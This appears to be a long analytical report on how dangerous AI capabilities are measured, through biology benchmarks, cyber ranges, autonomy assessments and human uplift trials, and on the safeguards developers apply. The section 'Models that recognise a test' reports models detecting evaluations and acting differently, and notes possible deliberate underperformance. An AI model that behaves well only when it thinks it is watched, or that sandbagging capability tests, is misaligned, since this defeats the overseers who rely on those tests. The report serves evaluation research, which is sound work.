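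Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on a virology benchmark, according to *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold. By April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had reached 52.0% in tests by SecureBio, higher than any expert's score.

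SecureBio reports a margin of error of only 0.3 points for that score, apparently because it ran the test at least ten times. A new set of 322 similar questions could easily move the score by two or three points. Repeating the same questions also doesn't show how well the score predicts success in a real laboratory.

A low score on the VCT was once good evidence of safety, because a chatbot can help in a laboratory only by giving correct advice, and one that cannot explain why a virus culture failed is unlikely to get a beginner through the work. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. The virologists got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but can still run a virology laboratory, so the test doesn't measure that ability. A beginner would also need access to pathogens and the tacit skill that comes from handling them. AI Frontiers credits these barriers with keeping the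 number of capable people small. The VCT also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it doesn't directly test the knowledge that matters most.

The test now rules out few models, because nearly all of them pass it. In 2025, all but one of the leading models tested beat the expert average. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even a model built for programming, which did no better in virology than other open models, roughly matched the experts. On SecureBio's companion test, which covers especially worrying human pathogens, every model evaluated in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) beat the human reference, with scores from 48.3% to 61%.

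If a regulator had set the cut-off at the expert average of 22%, the test would now flag nearly every new model. Its sensitivity would be close to 100%, but its specificity would be close to zero unless almost all of those models were actually dangerous. The regulator could raise the cut-off, but couldn't tell from the scores where between 22% and 100% the danger begins.

Published VCT scores are also hard to compare. SecureBio describes a test of 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a full set of 279 and gives results for only the 107 that need no images. Human experts often answer only the questions in their field, while models answer all of them.

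Refusals distort the scores too. Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's pathogen test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a capable model can get a low score, but if they leave refusals out, the score covers only the questions the model answered, which may be easier than the others. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a longer task and then completed part of it anyway. A screening programme would need to specify whether it was testing models with or without refusals, since an attacker may find a way round them.

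Developers rely on more than one score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions, partly because the newer model shared several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

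Judgements of this kind can use evidence that a score omits. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 included about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three experienced biologists. They gave it a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to plan experiments, and its plan largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. But nobody can calculate an error rate for a judgement unless other assessors can apply the same rule to the same evidence, and they can't do that if the company's staff haven't written the rule down.

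### Simulated networks

Cyber tests come closer to the harmful act, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same skills as breaking into a real one. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests a skill in isolation, and an attacker has to use many skills in sequence.

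AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test the whole attack chain. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a simulated company's network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Folkerts and colleagues used the range in a 2026 study of AI agents. Anterola and colleagues treat that study as the best public stand-in for the abilities described in companies' cyber thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

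A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, but chance can greatly affect results from so few attempts. Two models that each finished 45% of the time in the long run would differ by three or more completions in about one in four such comparisons. The later version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had passed before, which is better evidence of a real gain. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computing part of that range, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

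The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, so the range does not test how an attacker gets in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. It also concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

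AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

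| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Deliberately planted weak path | None planted |
| Security | Weak | Stronger controls, but no security team watching |
| Best early result | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |
| Weaker model's result | Claude Opus 4.6, no completions but 16 steps on average | GPT-5.6 Sol, no completions |

The new range still leaves out important parts of a real attack, such as a security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring capability, but the result therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

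Another way to check a test is to see whether an independently built one ranks models in the same order. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, tested models on attacking current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate on the easy tasks was 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, which agrees with AISI's ranking. This is encouraging, but only two models were compared, and both tests could miss the same things.

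Success on Zero Energy is much stronger evidence of danger than a high VCT score, because the model carried out the attack itself. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 models had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. That verdict would be a false positive only if the models succeeded mainly because the range had no defenders. An evaluator could test this by adding defenders to the range.

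### Judging whether a model can do research alone

Autonomy tests measure what a model can do without human direction. Developers watch most closely for the ability to automate AI research, which could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner.

METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another required Mythos to do open-ended research and write a report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording.

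For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment that used far more of Anthropic's internal information. An evaluator's access matters as much as the quality of its tests when its verdict depends this much on what a company chooses to share.

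Autonomy has one possible reference standard, which is whether research actually speeds up. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the past rate of AI progress, projecting it forward, and treating a model as above the threshold if progress departs from the trend. Anthropic used a similar test for Opus 5.5 and found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A measured speed-up would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of an easy test. But the developer would see it only after its researchers had been using the model, so the measure gives little warning. It may be more useful for checking past screening results than for screening new models.

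### The same model under different thresholds

Even perfect measurements would not produce consistent verdicts, because companies define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions for hacking. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps with serious attacks enough to add severe expected harm. It also requires a comparison with what attackers could do without generative AI, which OpenAI's does not.

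A range can show directly whether a model meets OpenAI's definition. Applying Google's definition also requires estimates of how many people would misuse the model and how much they could have done without it. The same result of 12 successes out of 12 could therefore be clearly positive under one company's definition but inconclusive under the other's. This means a test has a separate sensitivity for each threshold.

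Outsiders often cannot check companies' verdicts on their models, because companies tend to use private tests. To allow such checks, a developer would have to publish at least the version of each test, how it treated refusals, which tools the model had, how many attempts it was given, and what score would have changed the decision. Laws that require companies to publish summaries of their testing could require these details without prescribing any particular test.

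### How tests miss abilities

Weak elicitation is the best-documented cause of false negatives. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites this case as evidence of how badly a test can underestimate a model. A regulator who saw only the first result could have set safeguards suited to a far less capable model.

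Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in each attempt on its 32-step range. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attacker with more money than the testers might therefore get a better result from the same model.

A pre-release test can also be accurate when it is done and go out of date later, even if the model has not changed. Barnett and Thiergart point to benchmarks on which one model's scores kept rising as people built better tools around it. Some improvements have brought models up to the level of much larger ones. Retesting would catch the change only if the developer did it whenever important new tools appeared.

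Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model can score too high by cheating, and an accidental shortcut in a cyber range can make an attack look easier than it is. Testers can often find these errors by reading the record of what the model did, but they can't use that record to find an ability that never appeared in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become common enough to affect how much some tests can be trusted. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. In AISI's tests, summarised in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

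Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% |
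| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed this | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |

These rates do not show a trend, because each measures something different. The two for Opus 4.6 are the most useful to compare. If both came from the same interactions, a tester who relied on suspicion stated in the model's output would have noticed only about 3% of the cases in which suspicion was present.

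A model's awareness that it is being tested most distorts tests of behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users. These tests are meant to show how a model acts when it thinks the situation is real, so one that behaves well because it suspects a test can wrongly appear safe. Hobbhahn reports experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need access to models' internals to test for deception properly. cheema complains that Anthropic published how often awareness occurred in Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators need that estimate to correct the test results for awareness.

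Capability tests are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour to a model knowing it is being tested. Any capable model can presumably tell that a multiple-choice virology question comes from an exam, but knowing this does not help it find the answer, so a high score earned honestly is still valid. A low score is open to doubt because the model could have deliberately underperformed. The 43% rate comes from tests of behaviour, so it is not an estimate of how often capability tests give wrong results.

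A law that requires tests for help with weapons or hacking depends mostly on capability tests. If a model detects that it is being tested, this weakens only the negative results, meaning those that find no dangerous capability. Loss of human control, one of the EU code's four risks, depends partly on how a model tends to behave. When a model detects a test of that behavior, this undermines the reassuring results that a developer most wants to show.

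### Whether a lower bound is good enough

Barnett and Thiergart conclude more generally that, because a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, a model's failure on a test shows only that the testers' methods did not work. The testers have no principled way of telling whether better methods would. A safety argument usually needs an upper bound, because it claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

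The argument is weaker for misuse by people than for models acting on their own, as Barnett and Thiergart accept. To rule out misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that attackers could bring out, which is possible in principle if the testers are better at it. They may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks, but these disappear if the weights are public or stolen. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not outdo a government with large resources. A model acting on its own is a harder problem because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

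Developers usually reply that they do not need an exact upper bound, because their safety margin gives them time to test again before a model reaches the threshold. Doctors similarly respond to a borderline result by scheduling another test in six months. Barnett and Thiergart object that such a margin works only if lesser abilities appear far enough before dangerous ones. If the gap is smaller than expected, a model could develop the dangerous ability between two tests. There would be no gap if one underlying improvement produced both the lesser and the dangerous ability at once.

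AISI's ranges offer some evidence both for and against the view that capability tests give early warning. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 could complete half of the steps before any model had finished. The step count would therefore have given a warning, although Mythos Preview came out only about two months after Opus 4.6. On Zero Energy, completions jumped from none for GPT-5.6 Sol to every finished run for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that relied on completions would have had no warning before the full ability appeared.

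Repeated testing also reduces misses due to chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, but thirty in a row only about 4% of the time. More attempts would have done much less for GPT-4 Turbo in its first test, where the main fault was in the scaffolding. Correcting that miss took a different team with a different method, which is a good reason to require outside testers and to let them change the setup.

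The reply is strongest when the model is hosted and attackers have limited resources. The developer can test with safeguards off and a generous budget, add a safety margin, and restrict the model later if a retest finds dangerous capabilities. If the weights are open, the developer can't restrict the model after release, so the margin has to cover every tool that anyone will build afterwards. A test after training could also come too late for a model that might act on its own during development.

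A wider margin lowers the cut-off, which flags more models that are really below the threshold. Developers could start collecting the evidence needed to choose the margin's size now, by retesting their old models each year with the latest tools and publishing how much the scores had risen. A small margin would be enough if scores typically rose by a few points, but if rises like GPT-4 Turbo's were common, a pre-release test that found no dangerous capabilities would justify very little confidence.

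## Trials that measure whether AI helps people do dangerous work

A capability test scores the model alone. That may be enough for hacking, because a model can carry out an attack itself. In biology a person has to do the laboratory work, so human uplift trials are the nearest thing to a reference standard for the quicker capability tests. These trials usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Most of these trials have been too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

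### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of practical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ("LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots). Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

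The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%, so a regulator who would act if a model doubled a beginner's chances would learn little from this result.

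The trial was too small because the work was much harder than its planners expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates actually observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are, in effect, the trial's sensitivity as a confirmatory test. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

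Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A doubling is therefore plausible, but a fivefold effect is unlikely. A real attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks, so getting further through the steps might matter even though it did not lead more people to finish in the trial.

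Participants had trouble getting good help. The models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known: 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

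| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Developers often ask such specialists to interpret test scores, so this inaccuracy is a reason to check their judgement against trials.

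After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the chance at 0.7% if a later trial were to find that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. These estimates are guesses, and they cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks. But they connect a trial result to an estimate of harm, which a test score alone does not provide.

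### Fourfold gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when beginners worked only at a computer. Their 57 participants attempted eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background worked both with and without AI. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, each worked under only one condition. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

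The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so on many of these problems a participant could have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. That isn't possible in a laboratory, where a person has to carry out the instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

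This gap matters for screening because both trials used some of the same models. One was OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored most virologists on questions in their own specialities, so a question set would have flagged it. Zhang and colleagues' trial appears to confirm that result, but Active Site's does not. The positive looks correct if the threshold is about designing or planning something at a computer. If it is about helping a beginner through laboratory work, Active Site's trial is more relevant, and the question set may have given a false positive.

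A false-positive rate can't be calculated from this because it is a single comparison and Active Site's interval does not rule out real uplift. But the comparison undermines the assumption that a model with expert-level answers can make a beginner competent. A law that imposed costly safeguards based on a question-set score alone would rely on that assumption.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If that is typical, ordinary safeguards would reduce the risk from a model that screens positive by less than a regulator might hope.

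### Smaller trials, with beginners and experts

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still favour the AI group by at least that much about one time in four. After second attempts, four of the five in the AI group had succeeded. The total for the other group is unclear, because the paper reports one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more similar.

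The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift trials should record in detail where AI helps or misleads people, rather than aim for statistical significance. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Observations like this could help a developer design safeguards, but they are less useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether a model is above a threshold and defend the decision if the developer challenges it.

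Trials with experts have mostly tested written plans. To test Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained. Any one of these errors would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
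|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But Anthropic had decided that a result would be notable only if the average fell below 1.8 errors, and even the best protocol had two. A model can therefore help people and still not meet the threshold. The evidence for differences between models is weaker. People using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people who used the older Opus 4.5 and had an extra day, so differences of about one error may be due to the conditions or chance.

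In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The trial had no comparison group working without the model, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed to each plan.

A later exercise, for Claude Mythos 5.1, had the same weakness. Anthropic compared two teams that included specialists with three teams of general microbiologists, and all five used the model. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, but there were no unassisted teams to show how much the two groups' work would have differed without it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the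 model, but such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

In November 2026 Reflection, an American developer, published a trial of its open-weight model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

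Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because no participants worked without AI. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able, or the model may help a small minority a great deal, and a small minority is enough for a catastrophic risk. The trial gives weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. That is relevant to whether withholding Beam would achieve anything, but it is little help in judging whether either model is above a threshold.

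### Amazon's two-stage test

Amazon provides the clearest example of preliminary signals followed by a confirmatory comparison. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans that nobody would carry out. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

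The participants were in three groups:

- The crossover group planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another.
- The control group planned without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group planned with the model from the start and did not return.

This design separates two kinds of help. "Generative" uplift is help with making a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans made without the model. "Revisionist" uplift is help with improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

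Two of the measures served as preliminary signals. One was whether experts rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The other was whether at least 70% of the plans involved detailed technical instruction from the model. The researchers would confirm "material uplift" only if the model improved plans by a statistically significant amount, and by at least 10% of the grading scale, in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons.

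| Type of weapon | Expert-level instruction | Detailed technical instruction | Material uplift confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | No |

Both signals were positive for all four types of weapon, so they could not distinguish the one type that the comparison confirmed from the other three. Raising the cut-off for expert-level instruction to 50% would have removed the biological and nuclear alarms, but no cut-off would have removed the chemical alarm while keeping the radiological one, because their scores were almost identical.

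One in four is a very rough estimate of how often such signals are correct. Even if the four types were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. All four results also come from one model, so they show how a two-stage test can work but don't give a predictive value for other models.

The confirmatory comparison also has weaknesses. The crossover group had four more hours to work on their plans, and nobody returned to revise a plan without the model, so some of the measured revisionist uplift may come from the extra time. Also requiring generative uplift guards against this but makes the test less sensitive, because a model that was useful only for improving existing plans would pass. Chemical plans did improve on some practical measures after revision, and the rule counted this as a negative result.

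Still, Gupta and colleagues describe their rule in enough detail for another company to apply it, which few developers have done. Amazon also added safeguards in response to the confirmed result, and when retested, the model was below the thresholds.

### Trials twice a year

A trial like Active Site's cannot easily fit between the end of a model's training and its release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, about twice the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most tests. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, points out in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

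Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first. Developers would keep using quick tests on every model, and the trials would check whether people were still interpreting the results of those tests correctly. This is more like periodically checking a laboratory's instruments against a known standard than like medical screening, where each patient who screens positive has a biopsy.

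Finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site needed a team of four working on little else for more than a year. Its trial cost $1.9 million. By comparison, Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A benchmark can be used again on later models, but it loses much of its value once they all beat the experts, which can happen within months.

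For a developer, the larger burden would be waiting. If every model with a positive result had to go through an eight-week trial before release, the test itself would cause a delay, which is one of the responses a positive result is supposed to justify. Running the trials separately avoids this, but a dangerous model might then be in public use for several months before a trial revealed the problem.

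Righetti accepts that drawback only when a decision can be reversed, so the proposal does not cover open-weight releases. It also excludes cases where the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial. Beam falls under the first exception because Reflection released its weights. Reflection did so after a 20-person planning exercise, and said that its laboratory trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage. Reflection could reply that people can already download Kimi K3, so holding Beam back would prevent little harm. That may be true of Beam, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight one, small increases in risk could add up to a large increase that no trial has examined.

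Trials would also need a different design to support a law that applies to individual models. Active Site's participants could use models from three companies, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. This was realistic, since an attacker could also switch between models. But if the trial had found strong uplift, a regulator would not have known which company's model to restrict. Righetti notes that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place, but measuring each model's effect would require a separate group for each one. With success rates as low as 6.6%, those groups would have to be large.

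Righetti also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters can take months to develop.

### Are beginners the right people to test?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Active Site tested the wrong group. People with some training know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a trial with beginners found an effect, trained people might have been getting dangerous help from AI for years. Past attackers tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

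A commenter replied that beginners far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of others, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million people, but 0.2 among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On those figures, the experts would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible, because a beginner's chance of completing a whole attack may be close to zero.

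The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps novices or more knowledgeable users more. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice mistakes outside their own field. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all their participants were near beginners.

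Whom a trial should recruit depends on the threshold. Companies' lower biological thresholds concern people with limited expertise, so trials with beginners are a reasonable check on them. Gupta and colleagues left experts out because experts might already be able to plan an attack. The higher thresholds concern help with new weapons, and a trial with beginners cannot show that a model is below one of those. For experts, the forum post suggests having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, varying the order between people. This compares each expert with themselves, so it matters less that some have three years of experience and others twenty. It is hard to find two equally difficult tasks and to make sure that doing the first does not teach people how to do the second.

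MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more evaluations with human participants and to work with outside groups to develop new tests of the higher threshold. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this kind.

### How long a result lasts

The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and a negative result for those models can't rule out that the much more capable ones released since help people do dangerous work. People have probably also become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

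The trial's estimate that about 7% of beginners can do this work without AI should stay useful longer than its other results, because it does not depend on which models were available. Experts had disagreed widely about this figure before the trial, and planners of the next trial can now use it to recruit enough people. After seeing the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had overestimated the effect of AI the first time, but forecasters have also tended to underestimate how quickly benchmark scores would rise.

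Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill, and Reflection has yet to report results from its laboratory trials. Trials published since then, including those for Mythos 5.1 and Beam, tested planning and not laboratory work. When a question set flags a current model, developers and regulators therefore have no recent practical trial large enough to show whether the warning is correct.

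## What followed when a model tested positive

Developers have acted on positive results without waiting for a trial to confirm them. Wilson and Jungner would have asked whether acting did any good, since they thought an accepted treatment was perhaps the most important of their principles. For a dangerous capability, a treatment is anything that makes severe harm less likely once a test has found the capability. Repairing the computer systems that a model could attack would count, even though it doesn't change the model.

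### The possible responses

All twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 promise safeguards on how people can use a model. Eleven promise to protect the model's parameters from theft, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Companies have also warned outsiders about what their models can do.

| Response | How it is meant to reduce the danger | Possible once anyone can download the model? |
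|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Partly: a copy refuses until someone retrains it |
| Filters | Separate AI systems block dangerous requests and answers | No: whoever runs a copy can leave them out |
| Access by application | Only approved users get the model's full abilities | No |
| Protecting the parameters | Thieves cannot copy the model and run it without safeguards | No |
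| Warning those at risk | Defenders repair or replace what the model could attack | Yes, but they have less time |
| Delay | Developers and defenders get time to prepare | No |
| Non-release | Outsiders never get the model, though staff may still use it | No |

Filters are a major safeguard for models that anyone can use online. Anthropic trains its filters, called classifiers, on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests. They check what the user types and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Slower, more powerful classifiers look afterwards for "jailbreaks", ways of getting round the safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock answers to most questions in a subject rather than just one.

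Filters don't help if a thief copies the parameters and runs the model elsewhere. Anthropic has more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the parameters take up so much data, copying them should take long enough for someone to notice.

### Stronger biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic first used these protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but its policy called for them whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below the biological threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August.

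The change was substantial, because earlier Claude models had relied on training to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft. But testing probably decided only its timing. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected later models to be more dangerous, so it started preparing the safeguards when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. This preparation meant that an uncertain test result did not have to delay the release.

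Nobody can tell from the number of biological attacks whether the safeguards worked, because such attacks are too rare.

### Mythos Preview and what defenders repaired

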